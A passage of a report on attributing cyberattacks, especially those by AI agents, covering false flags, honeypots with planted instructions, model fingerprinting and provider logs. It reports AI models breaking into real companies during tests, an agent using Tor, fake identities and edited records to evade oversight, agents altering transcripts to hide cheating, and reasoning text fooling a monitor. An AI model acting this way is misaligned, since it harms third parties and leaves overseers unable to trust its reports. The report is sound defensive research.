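
The guide ranks tradecraft highest, on the grounds that attackers can change their tools more easily than their habits. Zeltser's *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* gives practitioners a similar list but puts traces of a person's identity under a separate heading.

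According to the guide, attribution often takes weeks or months. The agencies can sometimes do it within hours, but their accuracy and confidence then depend on the data available. Rid and Buchanan also warn that having less time lowers the quality of attribution, and that political events may move faster than the investigation.

### Planted evidence

Analysts use an attacker's working hours and language to help identify them, even though both are easy to fake. A false flag is evidence that an attacker plants to make investigators blame someone else.

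On 8 April 2015 attackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air. They called themselves the CyberCaliphate and posted Islamic State propaganda on the company's website and social-media accounts. Their claim was plausible because jihadists had killed 17 people in and around Paris three months earlier. But by June French investigators suspected a group called APT28, which Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. The security company FireEye reported that the CyberCaliphate's website shared a block of internet addresses with servers that APT28 had used.

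During the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea on 9 February 2018, attackers disrupted the Wi-Fi, the official website and ticketing with a program that researchers named Olympic Destroyer. Within days, analysts reported that it resembled the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups. The strongest clue pointed to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools record their versions in each file they build, and the record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from a North Korean group's malware.

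Researchers at Kaspersky, an antivirus company, then noticed that the tools listed in the record could not have built this program, which needed a later version of them. Somebody had copied the record from the older file. The forgery was good evidence against the North Korean explanation, but it did not identify the forger. An analyst at FireEye found a better lead by connecting the attackers' servers to a domain name that hackers had used against American state election boards in 2016.

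The Cipher Brief, a security news site, argues that a false flag may be intended to weaken public confidence in attribution, and so the political will to respond, even if intelligence services see through it. By that measure, Olympic Destroyer could have partly succeeded even after Kaspersky exposed the forgery, because the public had already heard experts suggest three different countries as the culprit.

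### Time to know and time to announce

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions* separates establishing what happened from deciding to publish the finding. Outsiders can date the announcement, but usually only leaks reveal when a government first thought it knew what had happened.

| Attack | Early public naming of the state later held responsible | Official statement or charges |
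|---|---|---|
| American banks, from September 2012 | About four months, from officials quoted in the *New York Times* | Three and a half years, when the US charged seven Iranians |
| TV5Monde, April 2015 | Two months, from the press and FireEye | Ten years, when France blamed Russian military intelligence |
| Winter Olympics, February 2018 | About two weeks, from officials quoted in the *Washington Post* | Two years and eight months, when the US charged six Russian officers |

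These famous cases may not be typical, but they show that an official date can be a poor guide to how long the investigation took.

Governments have reasons to delay publishing evidence, since doing so can expose its source and alerts the attacker. After Kaspersky described Careto in February 2014, the operators dismantled the campaign within an hour, which stopped the spying but ended any chance of watching it. Rid and Buchanan still favour releasing more detail, because it makes an accusation more credible, lets other experts improve the analysis and helps potential victims defend themselves. Eichensehr (2020), a legal scholar, argues that public accusations should include enough evidence for others to check them.

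Bureaucracy may affect the timing of public attributions as much as strategy does. Lee (2021), in *Strategic Publicity?*, compiled the US government's public attributions to other states from 2010 to 2020. Relations with the accused country, American domestic politics and earlier attributions by companies had no systematic effect on the timing. Two case studies, one of them on the bank attacks, suggested that the organisation of the responsible agencies did.

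The broadest figures come from the *Attribution Tracker* of EuRepoC, a European research database. Most public attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, but some take 50 months or longer. These figures include attackers' own claims of responsibility, which tend to be quick. Official statements and criminal charges tend to be slower, so four months is probably too optimistic for a government's attribution.

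EuRepoC also measures the delay from the start of the intrusion, which may be long before the victim notices it. According to EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker*, news media in the EU report an incident eight months after it starts on average, and up to nine years after. Some of the delay before an attribution is therefore time when nobody was investigating. That part of the delay would not occur in an attack that causes an obvious emergency.

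Sanctions take longer still. SWP, a German research institute, studied the five cases behind the EU's cyber sanctions and found that months or even years passed between each incident and the sanctions. The EU imposed sanctions over NotPetya, for example, three years after the attack. It needed all its members to agree, and it relied heavily on American and British intelligence.

### When the intruder is an AI agent

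The AI agent MJ Rathbun was active around the clock, so its hours gave no hint of its operator's time zone. The times when someone starts an agent or gives it new instructions might provide one. An agent can also write fluent English for an operator who speaks none, and it has no old email address to reuse by accident unless the operator gave it one. Agents do make mistakes, but a mistake typical of one model points only to that model, which may have millions of users.

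This undermines the indicator that the 2018 guide ranks highest. If two unrelated operators use the same model and agent software, their intrusions may show the same habits, and an analyst could wrongly group them together. An analyst could also mistake one operator for two groups if that operator switches models halfway through a campaign.

Reused code may also become less useful for attribution. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes how a military agent could write new software for each target. It also cites malware that uses AI to rewrite itself, so a hash taken from one victim would not match the file found on the next victim's system. An agent that relies on popular hacking tools is no easier to identify, because anyone can get those tools.

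Investigators have often used an attacker's skill to narrow the list of suspects. Rid and Buchanan reasoned that only a few governments could have tested Stuxnet, because testing it required centrifuges like Iran's. This reasoning still works when an attack requires rare equipment, but it is weaker when the attack requires rare expertise, because anyone with access to a capable model can now get much of that expertise.

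Motive is also harder to judge. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) uses the standard categories of attacker, which are states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists, thrill seekers and insiders. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face fit none of these well. The closest match may be the hobbyists Lohn includes among the thrill seekers, who can cause accidental damage while probing other people's systems. An agent may steal a password because it is useful for a task unrelated to the victim. An analyst who takes the theft as a sign of crime or espionage would then look for the wrong kind of culprit.

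Even when a person has a political aim, the victim may find little trace of it. In an example by Dubber and Lazar, a state sponsor tells an AI agent to "disrupt elections in country X", and the agent chooses which network and server to attack, and on what day. They also consider agents that would retaliate automatically after an attack had cut off their government. By the time such an agent retaliated, the officials who set it up might be dead or out of office.

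Operators who fear exposure have a reason to delegate even more. They leave records when they rent servers and open accounts themselves, and they can avoid some of those records by having the agent get what it needs.

Agents could also leave misleading clues without anyone planning it. Ransomware gangs already copy the methods of state hackers from published analyses, according to an author quoted in TechTarget's *Case study*. A model trained on those analyses might use a state's methods because they work. A human attacker could exploit the confusion by leaving fake task instructions on a victim's computer to make a deliberate break-in look like a test gone wrong.

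Most of this is reasoned from how agents work, and few measurements support it. Lohn lists the difficulty of quick or exact attribution as one of 48 proposed features of cyber conflict that AI might change, and Dubber and Lazar write mainly about loss of control. Neither paper tests whether analysts are worse at attributing attacks by agents than attacks by people.

### The case that agents are easier to trace

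Agents may also leave more evidence than people do. A human hacker can plan an attack without writing anything down, but an agent running on a commercial model works through a provider that can keep records. Rid and Buchanan made a similar point about companies that rent out servers, though a model provider's records may also include the request that started the attack.

The GTG-1002 espionage campaign supports this view. Anthropic detected it in September 2025 through the attackers' use of its model, and publicly blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group two months later. That was faster than most of the official attributions above, although a company has fewer diplomatic reasons to wait than a government.

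But Anthropic was looking at its own records, while a victim first has to find out whose records to ask for. If the operator runs an open-weight model on private or stolen machines, no provider has records of the activity. If the operator opened an account under a false name, investigators still have to trace payments and connections. Agents are therefore likely to make attribution easier when they use a commercial model and its provider cooperates, and harder otherwise.

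Even if Hugging Face had asked every large provider to search customer activity, the search could have missed the intruder, because the relevant records were in OpenAI's internal testing systems.

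## What the victim of an AI agent can see

Investigators who have only the traces on the victim's machines must first decide whether an AI agent was involved, because a person or a fixed script can often do the same damage.

### Signs that an agent was at work

The most obvious sign of an AI agent is speed. Hugging Face reported that its intruder carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Nobody could have typed all that, but ordinary attack scripts are just as fast and can run on hundreds of machines at once. Rapid, parallel activity therefore rules out little besides a person at a keyboard.

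Quick changes of method after a failure are better evidence, because a fixed script can do only what its author anticipated. The best-documented example is an extortion attack on a company's database, which the security firm Sysdig named JADEPUFFER. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) describes how the intruder created an account but failed to log in with it. Thirty-one seconds later it sent a 15-line correction for the specific fault, and the next login worked. Clark argues that a person would need much longer to find the cause and write the fix. That is probably right for a person working alone, but someone could have pasted the error into a chatbot and run whatever came back. A script with prepared alternatives is a less likely explanation, because the intruder made several other corrections that each fitted a different fault.

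The code may contain explanatory comments. JADEPUFFER's code was full of plain-language explanations, including which databases offered the highest return. People rarely annotate a command they will run once, whereas language models do so by default. Such comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person may have requested it and run it by hand, or added the comments to mislead investigators. The comments can also be false. According to one, the data had already been copied to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of that.

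Agents sometimes persist oddly with something that isn't working. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) set up decoy services that asked each visitor which AI model it was running on. One agent, running on a Grok model, tried to connect 123 times under 41 model names in 69 spellings, and gave its real name only once. A badly written script can also repeat itself for hours, and password-guessing programs repeat attempts by design, so the content of the attempts is more informative than their number. Many agents in the experiment claimed to be retired models, probably because those names are common in the text that models learn from.

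A defender can also plant text that a script would ignore but a language model might read as an instruction. In sessions weeks apart, JADEPUFFER's intruder reacted to text on the target in a way that made sense only if the intruder had understood it. This is evidence against a script but doesn't rule out a person, who could also have understood the text.

### An early trap for agents

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) combined planted text with timing to rule out both scripts and people. A honeypot is a decoy server that its owner leaves open to attack so they can watch the attackers. Reworr and Volkov ran theirs at ten internet addresses for about three months and gave some of them names that suggested government defence systems. They used the login message, files and the output of common commands to ask any language model reading them to type a meaningless command. If a visitor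 complied, the server displayed a request for the visitor's original instructions.

An ordinary script should not comply with instructions, and a person should take several seconds to read them and type a reply. The researchers' own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds. The researchers therefore treated a visitor that complied as a potential agent, and one that also answered quickly as a confirmed agent. Speed alone would not have distinguished agents from ordinary bots, because most of the ordinary bots that attacked the honeypot were just as fast.

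The honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight came from potential agents. One had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands and was probably a person who happened to follow the planted instruction.

These results can't show how common AI attackers were, because an agent that ignored the text would have looked like a script. Rare attackers are also hard to detect reliably. A test that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 ordinary attempts would have raised about 81 false alarms over the same period, ten times the number of potential agents. The problem is smaller in 2026 because agents are more common, but an alarm is still weak evidence without some idea of how often agents attack that kind of server.

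Planted text has also become less useful for identifying the attacking model. Pasquini and colleagues put similar instructions on a decoy server, telling each agent to report its model, and ran five current models against it for a total of 30 runs. No agent gave the right name. The agents sent 27 replies of some kind, which could still have revealed that a language model was present. But every agent recognised the text as an attempt to manipulate it. In 12 of the 21 runs where nothing else revealed the experiment, the agent also described the server as a trap. A real attacker's agent could warn its operator in the same way.

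### Recognising the model

*Say Shibboleth* proposes a less conspicuous method. The decoy service asks for a model name as a routine part of connecting, then requires written explanations before releasing the passwords the agent is looking for. A program compares how often short sequences of letters appear in this writing and in samples from known models.

The researchers tested 15 models on seven kinds of attack. The stated name and the writing together identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs. The writing alone did so in 36% to 54%, depending on the decoy and on whether the program had seen the same task and agent software before. Random guessing would have been right about 7% of the time. Another decoy was used to identify the agent software instead of the model, from signs such as how long the software waits for a slow reply. It identified the right one of four products in 92%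 of runs.

Attackers can tell an agent to lie about which model it is. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the share of runs with a correct name fell from 95% to 8%. In the runs where the agent lied, the program still identified the right model from its writing 77% of the time. The test favoured the program, which already had samples of the same models writing for the same decoy.

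One remedy is for the program to accept a stated name only if it has writing samples from that model. For agents that gave false names, this raised accuracy from 8% to 79%, but only because the researchers had chosen names of models for which the program had no samples. An attacker could still easily get the wrong model blamed by telling an agent to use the name of a well-known one.

Other methods have lower error rates on easier tests. Pasquini and colleagues describe a system called Trace that identified the model family from an agent's typed commands in 98% of sessions, but the test used only seven candidates and one scenario. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies the model behind a web-browsing agent from what the agent does on a page.

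Encrypted traffic can also reveal an agent, because the size and timing of messages remain visible. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes AgentPrint, a classifier trained on the traffic between people and their agents. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), it recognised agents with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. In a larger benchmark, the balanced accuracy for identifying models, which is the average success rate across the models, was 97.7%. Collecting traffic between an agent and its user requires observing the agent's own connection, which an employer or a network operator may be able to do but a victim usually can't.

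Every intruder in the *Say Shibboleth* experiment was an agent, so none of these percentages is the probability that an AI carried out an attack. If a person had written the explanations, the program would still have matched them to the model with the closest style. Investigators therefore need separate evidence that an agent was involved before they ask which model it used.

### Attacks reported in 2026

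The public may learn little about such evidence, as the first breach by an AI agent notified to Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) shows. According to AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, published on 14 September 2026, the agent logged in to a system and searched the application for weaknesses on its own, then changed personal data and opened invoices. The agency was cautious because its information came from the affected organisation and its staff had not yet analysed it. It described the agent as an instrument used by a third party, which would make this human-directed AI use. Parker (2026), in *AI That Acts Alone Doesn't Decide Alone*, notes that the organisation's name, the model and the agent's full instructions are not public. Outsiders therefore can't check how the organisation recognised that an agent was involved, or how it ruled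 out an agent that had strayed from a legitimate task.

Sysdig published much more about JADEPUFFER, and people still misunderstood it. Its report of 1 July called the attack "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end" by a language model. The Next Web then reported that no human had directed it (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*). Within days, Clark said in an interview that a person had set up and directed the operation, supplied its servers and chosen the victim. Сизов (2026) relays the interview in *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* and notes that this did not contradict Sysdig's original claim, which concerned the technical work.

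The original report contained a hint of human involvement. Sysdig saw the agent use a password for the database but never saw it obtain one. Clark later said that somebody had acquired the password in an earlier break-in and supplied it. Knowledge that an agent does not appear to have gained during the attack is one of the few clues a victim can see that a person was involved. It is not conclusive, because the agent may have found the information somewhere the investigators couldn't see.

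The Bitcoin address in the ransom note was no more conclusive. It appears as an example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, which language models have probably seen many times, but it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins. The model may have reproduced the address from memory, or the operator may control the wallet. Clark could not tell which, because Sysdig had no access to the agent's instructions. Tracing the payments might therefore lead an investigator to somebody who had nothing to do with the attack.

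### From the agent to its operator

Even with clear signs of an agent, a victim can rarely tell who launched it, what its instructions were, or whether the person who launched it knew what it was doing. More detailed logs at Hugging Face would probably not have answered these questions, because an agent's instructions don't normally reach the victim's machines.

In one case investigators did see the instructions. On 30 July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a campaign by a Chinese-speaking operator whose agent had accidentally made its working directory available on the internet. The files showed that the agent ran on a DeepSeek model with an open-source program called Hermes Agent. Unit 42's Andy Piazza told IT Brew that the team could read the configuration files and the instructions to the models.

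Those files showed unusually clearly which decisions were the operator's and which were the agent's. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the operator started the campaign with one instruction sent through the messaging service Telegram and left, and the agent later picked a new target by itself. That target would have found it very hard to tell whether the operator or the agent had chosen it.

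The same person also carried out attacks by hand. Ampcus Cyber's *Chinese-Speaking Actor Uses DeepSeek and Hermes Agent for Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that security settings stopped the fully automated attacks, but that the person manually stole data from three organisations and ran commands on systems at eleven more. If one of those organisations had read about an autonomous campaign and recognised the attacker's servers, it could easily have blamed the agent for what the person did.

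Victims can also miss an agent's involvement. In May 2026 somebody flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with more than 2,000 malicious uploads, and its maintainers stopped new users from signing up for four days. The security company Socket reported the campaign on 13 May without mentioning AI. Four months later, three independent researchers linked it to OpenAI's agents (Johnson, 2026, *Researchers say OpenAI agents were behind May hacking campaign targeting RubyGems*).

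Some of the RubyGems packages had "oai" in their file names, and fifteen listed it as their author. That is weak evidence by itself, since anyone could have entered that name. Thousands of the packages also shared some text with posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki. The wiki incident was not in the news until September, so an imitator is unlikely to have copied the text in May. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems.

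The agents' purpose is still in dispute. They gave files names such as "evil.rb" and "exploit.rb", which most analysts would take as a sign of malice. OpenAI said the agents were carrying out "benign tasks" and that it had not been able to verify the claims about malicious packages. The researchers said they did not know why the agents had acted as they did, because the models' reasoning from the time was internal to OpenAI. Even a correct identification of the agents therefore did not establish their intent.

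### AI models that refused to help investigators

An agent can leave more evidence than people can read quickly, so investigators may need AI to analyse it. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its attack log with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The log contained many real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and the passwords in it inside the company.

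Hugging Face hosts AI models, so it was well placed to make that switch. A hospital or a water company might lack the hardware or staff, and could lose days. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends that organisations test their chosen model on real malicious files before they need it, and keep an open-weight model available as an alternative.

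Providers can't lift the filters for anyone who claims to be investigating a break-in, because attackers would make the same claim. Providers can, however, check people in advance. Pasquini and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 in their attack experiments through a membership programme for cybersecurity work, but left out other leading commercial models because they refused. A similar arrangement could help victims if they joined before an attack.

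## What AI companies' records can prove

If an agent uses a commercial model, its instructions pass through the company that runs the model. An investigator with access to that company's records may be able to read what the operator asked for, which the victim can only infer from the damage.

### What a provider may hold

At each step, an agent's software sends the provider a message and gets a reply. The message contains the operator's instructions (the prompt) and whatever the agent has just received, such as a web page or the output of a command. The reply contains tool calls, which are requests to run a command or open a page, and often reasoning text, which the model writes before it acts. The complete record of one run is called a transcript.

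*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that companies store all of this by default, with timestamps and identifiers for the user, the session and the model. It also recommends logs from the software around the model, because a faulty filter can cause a failure that investigators couldn't explain from the model's text alone. To rerun an incident, investigators also need the same model version and settings.

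Each kind of record helps with a different part of an attribution:

| Record | Question it helps to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their results | What happened, technically? | They leave out anything done by hand or with another model |
| Timestamps, session and model identifiers | Which system did it? | Somebody has to match them to the victim's logs |
| Account details and payments | Who launched that system? | The name may be false or the account stolen |
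| Prompts | Did anyone intend the harm? | Operators can lie to the model about their purpose |
| Reasoning text | Why did the agent take a particular step? | It may not reflect how the model arrived at the step |

The last three rows matter most, because they cover what a victim usually can't see.

### GTG-1002, an attack that people directed

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected customers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. It spent ten days mapping the operation, which it named GTG-1002, and banned accounts as it found them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

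The records contain good evidence that people directed the attack. Human operators entered the targets. Their software split each intrusion into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take. They also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. That lie is evidence of intent, since someone running an authorised test would not need to invent an employer.

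Anthropic's best-known claim is that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. In one of its two timed examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. People did about 1% to 14% of the work in these examples if it is measured by time, but their share would be much larger if it were measured by decisions to go ahead.

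There are several reasons to doubt the percentage. Anthropic could see only what went through Claude, so it would have missed planning, manual work and anything the attackers did with other models. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The attackers therefore had to check its results, and they may have done some of that checking outside Claude. Dan Tentler, a security researcher, said at the time that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else.

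Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", as SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) notes. But Anthropic's report doesn't explain how the company linked the accounts to the Chinese state, and it includes no internet addresses or file hashes that outsiders could check. The published evidence that people directed the attack is therefore much stronger than the evidence of who sponsored it.

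### Claude's break-ins during tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own past tests for similar incidents. By the next day, staff had found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs.

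All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in the prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the prompts did not limit where it could look for the text. In fact, the exercises were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built them.

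- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.
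- An unreleased research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down on schedule. It scanned about 9,000 others, broke into a real company's application, and stopped after recognising that the company was real.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything. Without the provider's records, nobody would have started an investigation.

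The first count was too low because the AI agent Anthropic relied on to find the relevant transcripts missed some. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found a fourth incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This moved the earliest known break-in from April to January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other incidents as serious as these four.

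The prompts are strong evidence that nobody at Anthropic ordered these attacks, because they described fictional targets. But like the GTG-1002 prompts, they presented the hacking to Claude as a legitimate exercise, so an investigator who read only that part could easily confuse the two cases. Anthropic's exercises really existed, with simulated machines to attack, whereas the people behind GTG-1002 entered the names of real organisations. Investigators therefore need to check a prompt against evidence from outside the transcript.

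### Why reasoning text is weak evidence

In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. The company's main evidence was Claude's reasoning text, in which it repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

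Three experiments contributed to the change. In the first, Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated new evidence that way in its reasoning text in only 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence but didn't do so in the middle of the task.

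In the second, staff replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the reasoning text acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model went ahead anyway stayed at about 45%. Telling the model bluntly that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

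In July, Anthropic had presented the fact that the research model stopped by itself as a hopeful sign. For the third experiment, staff replayed that run from the point where the model recognised the company. It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the original stop may have been luck.

Replays are imperfect, because another model has to simulate the outside world's responses and the transcript already contains the earlier misbehaviour. But they make it hard to rely on reasoning text to explain why an agent acted. The evidence that no person ordered the attacks comes from the prompts, so this problem doesn't weaken it. The problem matters more for predicting what an agent will do next, and whether it will stop when it meets a real target.

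Reasoning text can also mislead the software that searches transcripts for trouble. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the reasoning text led it to treat the environment as simulated. When staff removed that text and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. An investigator who uses AI to search transcripts should therefore run the search both with and without the reasoning text.

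### Meta, Google and the AI Security Institute

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another company during a test. A Meta spokesperson blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular" for the model's internet access (Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). An unnamed source said that the model had also changed the victim's internal systems (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*).

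Two days later, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta asking for the model's full instructions, complete transcripts including its reasoning, and a time-stamped timeline. Outsiders would need such records to check the company's account.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the later disclosures involving its tests had the same underlying cause as the one Anthropic announced on 30 July. One exercise used a company name that its designers thought was fictional, and several customers' models attacked the real website with that name. So announcements from different AI companies are not independent evidence of how often models do this.

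In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, the internet access was deliberate. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

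In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code, and when somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code. People outside AISI could see only what the agent did under its false names, but AISI could use its records to link those names to a test run.

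AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. The institute had no dedicated live monitoring of the test. Even with the transcripts, it could not be certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

### When the records are missing

Providers do not keep everything. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing for some approved customers unless the law required it.

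These retention periods are short compared with the time it can take to discover an incident. Anthropic found its January break-in seven months later because it still had the transcripts of its own tests. If a customer's agent had done the same thing and nobody had flagged it, the evidence would have been deleted by early March under a 30-day limit. It is therefore worth asking likely providers on the first day to preserve their records, before anyone knows whether AI was involved.

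If somebody has stolen or bought an account, its name and payment details lead to the wrong person. The prompts may still show that someone intended the harm, so investigators could establish that a person directed the AI without identifying that person. The provider can also close the account without knowing who is using it, which stops any agent that depends on it. An attacker could make it harder to prove intent and to stop the agent by splitting the work among several providers, as GTG-1002 split it among copies of Claude. Each company would then see a series of ordinary-looking requests.

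If someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware, investigators have to find the machine before they can read any logs of what the model was asked to do. Skilled attackers have reason to run models this way, so AI companies' records are likely to be most useful for investigating accidents and careless attackers.

### Too many records, and some false ones

Each of the seven runs in which Claude broke into real systems involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and people could not read thousands of transcripts that long. Harmful behaviour is also rare. Irregular found incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary simulations would raise at least 100 false alarms for every real incident. Harmful behaviour is also hard to distinguish from the task, because the logs of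 a hacking test are full of hacking even when nothing has gone wrong.

Investigators therefore use AI to read the records, but the AI can make mistakes or mislead them. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that these agents made mistakes that people took some time to notice. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. The investigators also could not rule out that the model doing the analysis had misled them, because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

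METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the alterations it found were small tests and easy to spot, and it saw no sign that agents had rewritten the record of the attack. It could not completely rule out such rewriting, because a good enough alteration would be undetectable. Most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, often because a computing environment had restarted.

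The 7% comes from a single incident in which many agents were trying to hide how they had cheated on a test, so it is not a general error rate for AI companies' logs. Even so, the incident shows that a provider should keep a copy of its logs where the agent can't change them, and that investigators should compare a transcript with records made elsewhere, such as the victim's logs, which the provider doesn't control.

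### Who gets to read the records

Transcripts can contain customers' personal data and business secrets. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes that companies include redacted logs in their incident reports and give investigators complete ones on request. It also describes obstacles, including privacy law, confidentiality agreements and uncertainty about liability, which can discourage a company from writing things down. A provider can search its own records immediately, as Anthropic did, but a victim in another country may need to make a formal legal request to obtain them.

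In practice, this often leaves the investigation to the provider, which has an interest in the result. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend. That was the more comfortable conclusion for a company that sells the model. In September Anthropic reported serious alignment problems and said that removing certain training exercises from Mythos 5 had been a mistake. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction that made it look worse, but anyone who needed an answer in August would have had the July assessment.

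Willison (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google had known since July of three cases in which its Gemini model entered protected systems. Google disclosed them in September, after the newspaper asked. Google said the cases did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company.

Outside reviewers can reduce this problem, though the company still controls their access. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and free use of its models, but did not otherwise pay for the investigation. However, OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine, and it could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also admits that it made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging other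 companies from inviting investigators in. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader in that it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Agent identifiers and logging duties

One proposal for linking the victim's evidence to the provider's is an agent identifier, a code that an agent would present to the websites and services it uses. The victim would find the code in its logs, and the provider could match it to an account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* already recommends that providers store anonymised user and session identifiers. The proposal would go further by making a code of this kind visible to the victim.

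Identifiers would work best for accidents. The owner of a badly configured price-monitoring agent has no reason to hide, so a company whose servers the agent flooded could use its identifier to get it stopped quickly. Attackers would remove the identifier or copy somebody else's. An agent might also drop its identifier without any human wanting it to, as AISI's agent in effect did when it used Tor and invented identities. Investigators could therefore use an identifier as a lead, but they could infer little from its absence.

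Logging requirements make sure that the provider has records to match. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that companies keep complete logs for a fixed initial period, and for longer if an investigation begins or if the agent has riskier tools, such as access to accounts that can make purchases. It also suggests limiting which customers can opt out of log storage. Without regulation, companies can choose whether to do any of this.

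The EU's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to record events automatically, and their providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But an ordinary coding agent may not count as high-risk, even if it can do a lot of damage.

Longer storage also exposes more private conversations to thieves and governments. A narrower duty could require companies to keep only account identifiers, times and the names of the tools an agent used. Those records would often be enough to find the account and stop the agent, but investigators would lose the prompts, their best evidence of whether a person had asked for the harm.

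## How OpenAI's agents were identified as the Hugging Face intruder

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had the traces of the attack and OpenAI had the transcripts. The two companies connected the traces to the transcripts on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and a week after Hugging Face had ended it. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the most detailed account of what the company knew on each date. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a joint study the same day. It examined what the agents did and why, but not how OpenAI found out, so the evidence for that part comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

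### Warnings from May to July

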